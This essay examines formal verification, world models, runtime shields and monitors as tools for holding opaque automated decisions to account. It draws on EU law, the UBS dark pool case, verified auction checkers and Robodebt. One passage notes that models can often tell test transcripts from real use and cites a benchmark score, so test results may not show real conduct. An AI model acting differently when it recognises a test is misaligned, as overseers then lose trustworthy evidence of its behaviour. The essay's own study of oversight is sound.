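# Formal verification and world models as tools for holding opaque AI decisions to account

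## What accountability requires and what a formal check can supply

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes the requirement in a mathematical language, describes how the system and its surroundings behave, and runs a program that searches for a proof that the requirement always holds, or for a case in which it fails. Chip makers have long used the method to find faults in circuits. People began applying it to artificial intelligence more recently, partly for legal reasons. Banks, welfare offices, hospitals and carmakers hand decisions to programs whose workings nobody can follow, and a regulator who cannot follow a decision has trouble establishing whether it broke a rule and who should answer for it. A proof about what a program can and cannot do might help, because the person who relies on the proof need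 not understand the program. How much it helps depends on how well people can describe the domain in mathematics, which is easier for a stock exchange with written rules than for the habits of pedestrians.

### Accountability and opacity

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word often means little more than good conduct. Bovens was writing about European institutions, so his forums are mostly parliaments, courts and audit offices. The consequences need not be legal penalties. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody still counts as a forum, since a critical report may lead a parliament to act. But if no consequence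 is possible, the actor is merely volunteering information. Bovens also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because an agency can publish everything it has without any particular body having to scrutinise it.

Under this definition, an AI system cannot be the actor, because Bovens's actors are people and organisations, which can owe an explanation and face consequences for a bad one. The party accountable for an automated decision must therefore be a person or organisation that built, bought, configured or ran the system, and the practical difficulty is finding out which.

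Opacity makes that harder. A system is opaque when neither the people it affects nor the people who oversee it can trace its decisions to reasons, whether because of secrecy, complexity or learning. A lender may understand its scoring formula but withhold it as a trade secret, in which case a court order to disclose it solves the problem. Disclosure alone achieves little for a benefits program that several contractors have extended over twenty years, because every line may be readable while the whole is too complex for any one person to understand. A neural network has no written rule to disclose. It acquires its behaviour by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters to fit data, and a developer with full access to them may be hardly better able than an outsider to explain its decisions.

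Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, name neural networks as a typical source of systems that are both reliable and inscrutable. They also warn against software that generates explanations after a decision is made, because users may trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with an explanation. Different kinds of opacity can also combine. A credit score, for example, may come from a learned model inside a tangled program that its owner claims is a trade secret.

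### What European law asks for

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court there found that the firm had infringed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding then asked what the firm must do in practice.

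The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may well be appropriate. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

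The judgment deals effectively with secrecy, because it names a forum that can see what the customer may not. It helps less when a score comes from a neural network, because the firm still has to discover which principles it "actually applied" and may not be able to. The GDPR is also under revision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that member state governments agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules in October 2026, so the legal basis of the judgment could change.

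The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months and provide competent human oversight. Article 14 requires that overseers be able, among other things, to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

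None of these duties is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An opaque private system could therefore run for years without the logs an investigator would want.

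The postponement does not cover the separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That right has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable, but its current scope is unclear because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed.

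### Explaining one decision, guaranteeing all of them

The Court of Justice requires, and Article 86 grants, an explanation of a single decision. Formal verification yields a guarantee, which has a different logical form. If *f* is the system, *x* a case and *f*(*x*) the decision, an explanation identifies the features of one *x* that mattered, or a nearby case *x′* that would have been decided differently. A guarantee has the form "for every *x* in the domain, *f*(*x*) has property P".

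Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and truthfully explains that a higher income would have changed the decision. The lender could still be treating foreign applicants worse in ten thousand other cases. If the lender instead proves that changing only an applicant's nationality never changes the decision, the regulator learns something about every case, but the refused applicant still does not know why the application failed. Such a proof does not fulfil the lender's duty to explain. It helps the regulator, who has to judge the lender's practice as a whole and cannot read two million explanations.

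Testing falls between the two. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want regulators to put more weight on validation, by which they mean checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, both before and after release and with outside auditors. This often takes fewer resources than explaining a neural network, and for many systems it is the only option. But testing a sample of cases can only estimate how often a system breaks a rule. It can't show that the system never does, which is what an outright prohibition requires. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also grant that when a validated but opaque system goes wrong, the source of the error remains hard to find.

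Some guarantees cover the procedure for making decisions but not whether the rule itself is good. The best-known is procedural regularity, which Joshua Kroll and colleagues developed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). It means that the decision-maker fixed one rule before knowing the cases, applied it to everyone, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. Publishing source code does not establish this, because outsiders cannot tell whether the published code is the code that ran. Publication can also expose personal data or help people game the rule.

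Kroll and colleagues propose a remedy from cryptography. An agency first publishes a commitment to its rule, a string of digits that works like a sealed envelope, so outsiders cannot read the rule and the agency cannot later change it. With each decision, the agency also publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone who checks the proof can be confident that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the announced result, but learns nothing else. A court can later order the agency to reveal the rule. Where the rule involves chance, as in the US visa lottery, the scheme must also stop the agency from choosing the random numbers.

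Procedural regularity is a limited property, since even a rule that rejects everyone over fifty has it if the agency applies the rule to every applicant. The proof also does not show that the data were true. But it settles whether the agency followed its rule, so the overseer can focus on whether the rule is lawful, which is a question courts know how to handle.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) rejects the common demand to see inside an AI system before it is used in a hospital or courtroom. It argues that this is unnecessary when somebody can check the outputs independently. Societies license surgeons without a theory of surgeons' cognition, relying on examinations, monitoring of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw the licence. The paper also argues that seeing inside is insufficient, since a perfectly transparent system may have no monitoring, nobody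 responsible for it and no route of appeal. Knowledge of the internals may not lead to better conduct either. One clinical study it cites found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information in a model's internal representations and what the model did in its output.

Konrad and colleagues would authorise a specific use of a system, never the system in general, because performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on another. In an experiment they cite, consultants working with AI did better on many tasks, but on one beyond the AI's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. Authorisation would depend on six conditions: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each condition scores 0 or 1,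 and the result is the lowest of the six scores, so meeting five conditions cannot make up for missing one. A mathematical proof helps mainly with the independent checks, and they consider it decisive only within the formal system in which it is stated.

Unlike a surgeon, a neural network cannot appear before a disciplinary board and answer its questions, as Bovens's forum requires. Konrad and colleagues insist that their analogy is with the institutions around the expert, and they put the burden on a named "deployer of record". That seems right, but the deployer must then be able to give the board a substantive answer. Test results may not be enough, because models can often recognise a test. On one benchmark that Konrad and colleagues cite, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.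 A guarantee that holds whatever the system decides to do would not have this weakness.

### A tank with an opaque controller

Such guarantees exist, and a small example shows most of their parts. The water level *h* in a tank must not rise above 10. At each step a controller, say a neural network from an outside supplier, sets an inflow *u* between 0 and 2. Water leaves through a valve at a rate *d*, which the controller does not set and which can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The next level is *h* + *u* − *d*.

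The sentence "the level is at most 10 at every step" is the formal specification, a requirement exact enough that any history of the tank either satisfies it or does not. The equation for the next level, together with the range for *d*, is the world model, a description of how the system's surroundings behave. A verifier is a program or procedure that produces or checks a proof that every behaviour the world model allows satisfies the specification. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework, a proposal for general-purpose AI, uses the same three parts.

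If the controller may choose any inflow in its range, no proof exists, and the verifier returns a counterexample, a concrete situation that violates the specification. From *h* = 9.5, an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 0.5 bring the level to 11. This does not show that the network would ever choose 2 at that level. To settle that, somebody would have to analyse the network itself. The cheaper course is to make the question irrelevant with a shield, a check during operation that blocks or replaces any action which, according to the world model, could break the specification. Here the shield lets an inflow through only if

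*h* + *u* − 0.5 ≤ 10.

At *h* = 9 it allows at most 1.5. If the controller asks for 2, the shield substitutes 1.5.

Suppose the level *h* is now at most 10. First, the shield can always permit some inflow, because *u* = 0 gives *h* − 0.5, which is at most 9.5. Second, for any inflow it permits, the next level *h* + *u* − *d* is at most *h* + *u* − 0.5, since *d* is at least 0.5, and the shield has kept that figure to 10 or less. A tank that starts within its limit therefore always stays within it. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses, so it holds even if the controller is faulty or malicious, and the supplier could replace the controller without anyone having to redo the proof.

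Those two steps, when written down, form a certificate, which is a record of a proof that a second party can check without repeating the search for it. This saves little time for the tank, but for a large system, a verifier may need days to find a proof that a simple program can check in minutes. A regulator who runs that program does not need to trust the company's verifier.

Now the valve jams, and the outflow falls to 0.2. With the permitted inflow of 1.5, the level rises from 9 to 10.3. The proof is still valid, but it established only that the level never exceeds 10 if the outflow never falls below 0.5, and that assumption is now false. This is a model gap, a difference between the world model and how the world behaves.

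The shield cannot detect the gap by itself. At 10.3 its formula permits an inflow of 0.2, the jammed valve lets out 0.2, and the tank can stay above its limit indefinitely while passing every check. A runtime monitor can detect the gap. It is a program that compares the system and its surroundings with the specification and the world model during operation. The monitor calculates the actual outflow from successive levels as 9 + 1.5 − 10.3 = 0.2, which is outside the assumed range. It can then raise an alarm and shut off the inflow. The log might look like this.

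| Step | Level before | Inflow requested | Inflow allowed | Level after | Implied outflow | Outflow in assumed range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 0.2 | no |
| 3 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 0 (monitor) | 10.1 | 0.2 | no |
| 4 | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0 (monitor) | 9.9 | 0.2 | no |

An investigator can use these four lines to trace the overflow to a false assumption. The controller asked for too much water, but the shield cut the request to a permissible amount, so the network's supplier can show that the network did not cause the overflow. The shield applied its formula correctly, but its assumption that at least 0.5 always drains away was wrong. If the project's documents name whoever vouched for that figure, perhaps a maintenance firm that certified the valve, the forum knows whom to summon and what to ask. If the shield had let through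 2.0 at step 2, the same log would point to the people who built the shield. Without a written assumption, the investigator would see only an inflow followed by an overflow, and the supplier, the operator and the maintenance firm could blame one another.

The attribution has limits. The monitor infers the outflow from a level gauge, and a faulty gauge would leave the same trace as a jammed valve, so someone still has to inspect the equipment. Administrators also have to record who is responsible for the assumption, because the verifier can't determine that. In Bovens's terms, the formal check gives the forum a clear record of conduct and a standard fixed in advance. The accountability relation, including any duty to appear before the forum or pay for the damage, has to come from law and contract.

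The engineers could also have assumed no outflow, so that the shield required *h* + *u* ≤ 10. It would then have allowed an inflow of only 1 at level 9, and the tank would have reached 9.8 during the jam. But the tank would also fill more slowly near the top on every ordinary day. How much outflow to assume is a decision about risk, and the written assumption shows that somebody made it.

Even when a proof's assumptions hold, the system can also behave in ways people did not want. A shield that always sets the inflow to zero satisfies the "at most 10" specification but lets the tank run dry. Whoever wrote the specification presumably wanted water in the tank too, but did not write that down. A specification gap is this difference between the formal requirement and what people meant or the law requires. A monitor that checks only the formal requirement will never detect it.

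### World models written down and world models learned

The tank's world model is explicit, so anyone can read the claim that outflow is at least 0.5, dispute it, or test it by measurement. In current AI research, "world model" more often means a network that learns an internal representation of its surroundings from past observations and predicts how those surroundings will change. Such models can cover things nobody has an equation for, like the movement of a crowd, which makes them a tempting basis for guarantees in open environments.

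Suppose the engineers train a network on years of data from the tank. The valve worked throughout, the average outflow was 1, and the network learns to predict a next level of *h* + *u* − 1. On test data its error never exceeds 0.5. A cautious shield would allow an inflow only if the prediction plus 0.5 stays at or below 10, which is the same rule as before. When the valve jams, the network predicts 9.5 but the level reaches 10.3, an error of 0.8.

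The arithmetic has not changed, but the record is worse because it now contains a false assumption of the form "the prediction error is at most 0.5", which does not mention a valve and which no maintenance firm signed. The assumption also had weaker support than it seemed to, since the test data came from the same years of normal operation as the training data. A proof that takes the learned model as its premise has the same weaknesses. It shows that the system is safe in the network's model of the tank, and somebody has to supply separate evidence that the real tank is close enough to that model.

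Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction from assurance. A learned model may capture a correlation between poor visibility and collisions, but a safety engineer needs to establish the causal effect of worsening visibility or a degraded sensor on a particular vehicle, including in combinations absent from the data. Zou observes that operating limits and assumptions often remain outside the learned model. For the tank, the remedy would be to close the valve partway on purpose, measure the prediction error, and record the range of outflows within which the error bound has held.

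The evidence also has to fit the purpose. A network that predicts the tank's level well enough to schedule water deliveries may be unfit to support a promise that the tank will not overflow. *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a July 2026 post from Stanford Law School, holds that whoever deploys a system trained, tested or guided in a learned environment must establish that the environment is valid for the intended use before anyone trusts the system. Validation has to come first because one flawed environment can pass its error to every system trained in it and every certification based on it. The post also calls for a time-stamped record that links what the system perceived, inferred and did, along with the version of the model it was using.

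## Trading venues: checking a dark pool against its own published rules

Stock trading suits formal checks because so much of it follows written rules. Traders send orders to a venue, where a program called a matching engine pairs buyers with sellers. An order usually carries a limit price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Under the usual rule of price-time priority, the best-priced order trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. A matching engine responds only to messages and market prices, and its operator can record both, whereas anyone modelling a water tank has to guess what the valve may do.

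A dark pool is a private trading venue that does not display its waiting orders. Large investors use dark pools because other traders who saw an order for a million shares would move the price against them. But customers cannot watch the queue either, so they must trust the operator's description of how the pool works. In the United States, the operator files that description with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets.

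### What UBS disclosed and what it ran

The bank UBS operated one of the largest American dark pools. In a January 2015 order, the SEC (2015) found that UBS had broken securities law in many ways between 2008 and 2012. Two of the findings concern the matching rules.

US rules forbid a venue to accept or rank orders priced in fractions of a cent, except for stocks under $1, so that traders can't jump the queue by offering a trivial amount more. UBS stated in its filing that its dark pool accepted only orders priced in whole cents. But in June 2010 UBS launched an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which set a price by taking the best bid or offer on the national market and adding or subtracting a percentage of the gap between them. In an example from UBS's user manual, the best bid was $50.00 and the best offer was $50.02, so a buyer who added 10% of the gap had a price of $50.002. That buyer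 traded ahead of everyone bidding $50.00 by paying a fifth of a cent more per share.

UBS pitched PrimaryPegPlus almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency trading firms, and never mentioned it to about eight of the pool's roughly 35 existing subscribers. Another order type and faults in UBS's software produced further illegal prices. In total, the pool accepted hundreds of millions of sub-penny orders.

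The other finding concerns UBS's "natural-only crossing restriction". From March 2010, this feature let customers who paid to use UBS's trading algorithms avoid trading with firms that UBS had classed as "non-natural", again mostly market makers and high-frequency traders. Other customers could not use the feature, and many did not learn of it until July 2012. When one employee suggested telling a firm how UBS had classed it, a colleague replied that clients "do not need to understand how and when our algos trade against them".

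UBS paid about $14.5 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case fits Bovens's definition of accountability, because a forum could demand answers and impose a penalty, but it took years. The investigators also lacked some evidence, because for four months in 2010 UBS did not keep the data showing which orders used the restriction.

### A model built from the filing

*Case Study* (Ignatovich and Passmore, 2015) aimed to show that software could catch such problems. Ignatovich and Passmore had founded a London company, Aesthetic Integration, to sell a verifier called Imandra. They took the description of the pool that UBS filed in June 2015, after the settlement, and translated it into about 800 lines of Imandra's modelling language. In a letter to the SEC, Aesthetic Integration (2015) said the work took less than a week. The model is also a program, so it can process orders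 as the pool would. Writing it requires some precision, because Imandra rejects a model that lists an order type without defining how to price it.

Ignatovich and Passmore then wrote down properties the pool should have. Their sub-penny goal is that no order left in the book has a sub-penny price once the pool has processed every message and made every eligible trade, whatever state it started in. A proof would cover infinitely many combinations of orders and settings.

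The wording of that goal leaves a specification gap. The law forbids a venue even to accept a sub-penny order. Among other faults, the SEC found that UBS's router, the program that decides where to send an order, sent the pool sub-penny orders marked to trade immediately or be cancelled. Such an order never waits in the book, so a pool could accept it, execute it and still satisfy the goal. The law also allows an order to follow the midpoint between the best bid and offer, even when that midpoint falls on half a cent, but a trader may not enter the same half-cent price as a limit. Ignatovich and Passmore say their encoding is only one possibility and leave the exact wording to regulators and the industry.

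Their information-flow goal addresses secret restrictions. A dark pool may have good reasons to stop two orders from trading even when their prices are compatible. A fund may not want to trade with itself, for example, or may insist on a minimum quantity. The question is whether anything besides the disclosed reasons can stop a trade. For a situation *s* in which the best buy and sell orders have compatible prices, let *D*(*s*) stand for all the facts that the disclosed restrictions depend on, and let *T*(*s*) be "yes" if the orders trade and "no" if they do not. The goal is that

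for all *s*₁ and *s*₂, if *D*(*s*₁) = *D*(*s*₂), then *T*(*s*₁) = *T*(*s*₂).

Suppose a pool secretly blocks high-frequency traders. Two situations could match on every disclosed fact but have different sellers, a pension fund in one and a high-frequency trader in the other. Only the pension fund's order trades, so the pair is a counterexample. The verifier can find it even if nobody suspected that restriction. Trade records alone are poor evidence here, as Imandra's *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing* points out, and they don't include the trades a restriction prevents.

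The method works only if the model contains the hidden feature, and a model built from a filing contains only what the operator disclosed. UBS's filings before December 2011 did not mention the natural-only restriction, so checking them would have missed it. Ignatovich and Passmore therefore propose two further steps: generating tests from the model to run on the real system, and replaying past orders through the model to see whether the real pool behaved differently. Either step might have exposed the restriction, but both need UBS's cooperation or its data. The case study reports counterexamples to two other goals, but no completed proof of the sub-penny or information-flow goal.

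### A ranking rule that cannot rank

Ignatovich and Passmore found one of those counterexamples while they were still encoding the filing. It involves conditional indications, which are expressions of interest that the pool may invite a trader to turn into a firm order. UBS described the priority of firm orders as "based first on price and second on the time of their receipt", and that of conditional indications as "based first on price, second on the quantity and third on the time". For an exact tie between a firm order and an indication, UBS stated that "priority is given to Resident and IOC Orders over Conditional Indications". Resident and IOC orders are both firm, but resident orders wait in the book while IOC orders trade immediately or lapse.

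The three buy orders below show a problem with these clauses, although each clause sounds reasonable. The prices and times come from the case study. The quantities are illustrative, and any would work as long as order 2 is larger than order 3.

| Order | Kind | Price | Arrival time | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | firm | 10.00 | 237 | 100 |
| 2 | conditional | 10.00 | 237 | 500 |
| 3 | conditional | 10.00 | 236 | 300 |

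Order 1 outranks order 2 because they tie on price and time and order 1 is firm. Order 2 outranks order 3 because both are conditional at the same price and order 2 is larger. Order 3 outranks order 1 because they have the same price and order 3 arrived earlier.

The ranking therefore runs in a circle. A sorting rule must be transitive, meaning that if *a* outranks *b* and *b* outranks *c*, then *a* outranks *c*. Here no correct queue exists, because each of the six ways to line up these three orders puts some order ahead of another that outranks it. A sorting program would still produce a queue, but the result could depend on which pair it compared first, so customers could not predict who would trade. Imandra reported the fault within two seconds.

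Ignatovich and Passmore blame the tie-breaking clause. Imandra, as the company is now called, has published a runnable version of the ranking model, which suggests that deleting the clause would not fix the problem. It yields another counterexample in which orders 1, 2 and 3 arrive at times 1, 2 and 0, with no ties. Order 1 now outranks order 2 because it arrived earlier, and the rest of the circle is unchanged. The problem remains because the filing, as Ignatovich and Passmore read it, ranks indications by size against each other but by time against firm orders.

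That reading is open to dispute. In the passage Imandra quotes, UBS never states outright how a firm order ranks against an indication that arrived at a different time. UBS could have answered that size determines only who receives an invitation first and does not affect the order book. Ignatovich and Passmore concede that the filing is ambiguous and that they did not consult UBS.

Their other counterexample is less damaging. They used Imandra to try to prove that, of two orders alike in arrival time, size and restrictions, the one with the better price trades first. The proof failed because customers could choose a setting, described in UBS's filing, that stops certain orders from trading when their own limit is worse than the midpoint. The pool was doing what those customers had asked, and the property being tested was too simple. A person therefore still has to decide whether a counterexample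 shows a fault in the system or in the specification.

The case study was both a sales document and an entry in a UBS innovation competition, where it took first place among 620 companies. Ignatovich and Passmore never saw the pool's code, so they checked UBS's disclosure, not its system. The ranking result would still be useful to a regulator. A running matching engine has to put the three orders in some sequence. If Ignatovich and Passmore read the filing correctly, either the engine's priorities were unstable or it followed a rule that UBS had not disclosed. A regulator could ask UBS which of the three orders trades first, then check the answer against the pool's records.

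### Checking the trading log

A group of academic researchers started from the records. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, studied the continuous double auction, which exchanges for stocks, currencies and commodities widely use. Each arriving order trades at once with whatever waiting orders it can, and any remainder joins the queue. They identified three properties that every such auction should have:

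- **Positive bid-ask spread:** no two waiting orders could trade with each other.
- **Price-time priority:** a waiting order trades only if the engine also completely fills every waiting order ranked above it.
- **Conservation:** the engine does not lose, invent or alter orders. If 40 shares of an order for 100 trade, 60 remain, with the same price and timestamp.

They then proved that any two matching procedures with all three properties will produce the same matches at every step when given the same instructions.

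For example, suppose seller A offers 100 shares at $10.00, seller B later offers 100 at the same price, and a buyer then bids $10.00 for 150. The buyer must get 100 shares from A and 50 from B. If the engine traded only 120 shares, it would leave a bid for 30 waiting beside B's offer at the same price, which violates the positive spread rule. If it took 75 from each seller, B would trade while A still had shares to sell, which violates priority. If it took all 150 from A, it would create 50 shares that A never offered. Because every correct procedure leaves the same orders waiting, the next instruction starts from the same position, and the same argument applies throughout the day.

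Garg and Sarswat checked the proof in Coq, a program for verifying mathematical arguments, and used it to extract a matching program that provably has the three properties. Their checker runs this program on an exchange's log of incoming orders and compares the resulting trades with the exchange's own. Because of the theorem, an exchange cannot explain away a mismatch as a legitimate difference in design. A mismatch means that the exchange broke at least one of the properties, provided the logs are accurate. Regulators already have access to such logs and do not need the exchange's source code, so a trade secrecy claim would not block the check. A match establishes something close to procedural regularity, but only for that day's trading. The theorem fixes who trades with whom and in what quantity, but not the prices, so somebody has to check those separately.

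The original checker was too slow for busy markets, taking 4 hours and 20 minutes to match two million randomly generated orders. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, cut this to 20 seconds by storing the waiting orders in search trees instead of lists. Ten million orders took 1 minute and 47 seconds. They also found a specification gap in Coq's standard library and had to prove a stronger guarantee. The library's guarantee about adding an item to a tree covered only the item's key, such as an order number, and would have held even if the tree had garbled the rest of the order.

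These checkers have found little in real data. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh, 2021) presents one for call auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a fixed period and matches them at a single price. The researchers ran it on one day's auctions in 100 large stocks at a real exchange, and it reported violations in three. In each, the exchange had left an order to sell at any price unmatched. The raw data for each also contained an entry with exactly the same price as the auction and the same time to the microsecond. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that a trader had sent this entry and suspected that it came from the exchange's own system. When they removed the unmatched sell orders, the checker no longer reported violations.

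Garg and Sarswat's 2022 test covered two stocks. The checker found nothing wrong in about 16,000 instructions for the first stock and a single mismatch in about 15,000 for the second, where the log recorded a cancellation before the order it cancelled. An investigator might well want that mismatch explained, but it doesn't prove that the exchange cheated a trader.

A regulator also could not use this checker unchanged on UBS's pool. There, two orders with compatible prices may both properly remain unmatched because they come from a customer that has refused to trade with itself, so the pool lacks a positive spread by design. A pool with crossing restrictions would need its own specification and uniqueness theorem. Garg and Sarswat also leave open how to specify the New York Stock Exchange's parity rules and iceberg orders, which reveal only part of their size.

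### The strategies that send the orders

*Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) describes finance as a stack of algorithms, with trading venues at the bottom, then the routers that choose among them, then the trading algorithms that decide what to buy and sell. The checks described so far cover only the bottom layer. The matching engine follows written rules, whereas a trading algorithm may be a neural network whose developers cannot explain why it made a particular trade.

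A proof about a venue covers every possible incoming order, so it holds regardless of the strategy that sent the order. Such a guarantee could have helped UBS in 2010, when its old algorithm platform was producing sub-penny orders. On one day in July, UBS sent more than 17,000 of them to other venues. A compliance officer had been asking for a fix since March, but colleagues preferred to wait for the replacement platform. An entry check that provably rejected illegal prices would have kept the orders out of UBS's own pool even if nobody repaired the algorithm.

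But a venue can match every order correctly while the market around it fails. Passmore attributes flash crashes, such as the trillion-dollar drop of May 2010, to the way trading algorithms depend on one another, which no single venue's rules describe. A trading strategy could also learn to profit by placing large orders that mislead other traders and cancelling them before they trade. Each instruction would be valid, so the checker would find no violations. Whether this is illegal spoofing depends largely on intent, which an order log does not record. The checker also does not verify timestamps, so it cannot detect whether one firm's messages had an unfair head start.

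Checking the log mainly helps the regulator narrow its investigation. If the log passes, the matching engine did not cause the day's problems, and the regulator can turn to the firms that sent the orders. If it fails, the venue has to explain a particular trade. Holding the trading firms to account would require a specification of acceptable trading, which is far harder to write than a rule for sorting a queue.

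### Regulators and tools in 2026

As of late 2026, market regulators do not appear to require formal models or accept them in place of written descriptions, although the evidence is indirect. In its 2015 letter, Aesthetic Integration asked the SEC to have venues file their rules in a mathematically precise language, check each day's trades against that specification and report any deviation. Aesthetic Integration (2016) also recommended formal verification to the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

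The SEC chose fuller disclosure, and its *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) introduced Form ATS-N, on which dark pools that trade listed stocks describe how they operate. Mondaq's *FIF Offers Recommendations on Streamlining Form ATS-N Filings* reports that an industry group asked the SEC to allow tables, charts and bullet points where they would suit better, which suggests that the form relies on prose. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) shows that the form was still in use that year. In November 2024 Passmore was still calling formal descriptions of venues for regulators a "pressing need".

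The tools have meanwhile become easier to use. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate source code into Imandra's modelling language and a newer verifier, ImandraX, to reason about the result. Its case studies include order expiry and fees at the London Stock Exchange. On the company's own benchmark of questions about program logic, adding the verifier closed a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points in accuracy. Automatic translation could save much of the week that the UBS model took. It also starts from code. The UBS study did not, although Lin and colleagues reprint its circular ranking as a counterexample from "a real-world trading venue".

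ImandraX can also divide a program's possible inputs into regions where the program behaves the same way. For example, a discount rule that depends on whether a customer is premium and whether the order exceeds 100 has four regions. If a supervisor applied this to code containing UBS's natural-only restriction, the restriction should appear as its own region, which the supervisor could compare with the filing.

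This depends on a faithful translation, because a proof about a mistranslated program may not hold for the original. Lin and colleagues propose that people inspect the regions for unintended behaviour. CodeLogician currently accepts only Python, and it treats opaque components as functions that might return anything, unless the user adds assumptions. An analysis could presumably treat a learned trading model this way. The verifier might then prove that the surrounding code caps the size of every order, but it could not determine whether the model manipulates the market. The regulator would also need evidence that the code it received was the code that ran, a problem Kroll and colleagues address with cryptographic commitments.

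## Benefits and tax decisions: writing the law as a program that can be checked

A welfare office or tax authority applies rules that a legislature wrote, often to people who depend on the money. The operator of a dark pool, by contrast, writes its own rules, and unhappy customers can trade elsewhere. Much of benefits and tax law is arithmetic with exceptions, so programmers can turn it into code and check the code. Governments have automated it for decades, sometimes with disastrous results.

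### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to try to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Services Australia, the agency responsible, acknowledges that it used averaged tax office income to calculate some debts when a recipient's reported income differed from the tax office's figures and nobody explained the difference. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

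The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits. From 2012, it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to a parliamentary committee's findings reported by NL Times (2020). It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. A later parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and had counted dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The first conclusion of the inquiry's report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending the law laid the basis for much of the misery.

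The two governments had automated different things. Robodebt calculated what people owed with a fixed formula that anyone could have followed on paper. The Dutch authority used a learned risk classification model, which, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), scored benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Officials used the scores to choose whom to check. A formal specification of benefits law could have exposed the fault in the Australian formula, but it would not have applied to the Dutch scores.

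### Averaging as a broken specification

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $200 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. These rates are invented, but the structure resembles the real one. For a fortnightly income *y*, the entitlement is

*E*(*y*) = max(0, 600 − 0.5 × max(0, *y* − 200)).

Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and has no income for the next 13. The agency pays $600 in each fortnight without income. Since *E*(0) = 600, the worker owes nothing. But the tax office has a record of $26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. *E*(1,000) is 200, so the agency concludes that it overpaid by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of $5,200.

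A specification that follows the law would work fortnight by fortnight. If *y*₁ to *y*₂₆ are the person's earnings and *p*₁ to *p*₂₆ the payments, then for every possible history

debt = the sum over all fortnights *i* of max(0, *p*ᵢ − *E*(*y*ᵢ)).

The averaging program replaces each *y*ᵢ with the annual total divided by 26. A verifier cannot prove that the two calculations always agree, and can return the worker's history as a counterexample. The proof succeeds if we assume that income is the same every fortnight. An expert who reported to the commission also identified this assumption, and wrote on Austaxpolicy that it was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, or for students, whose academic year straddles two tax years.

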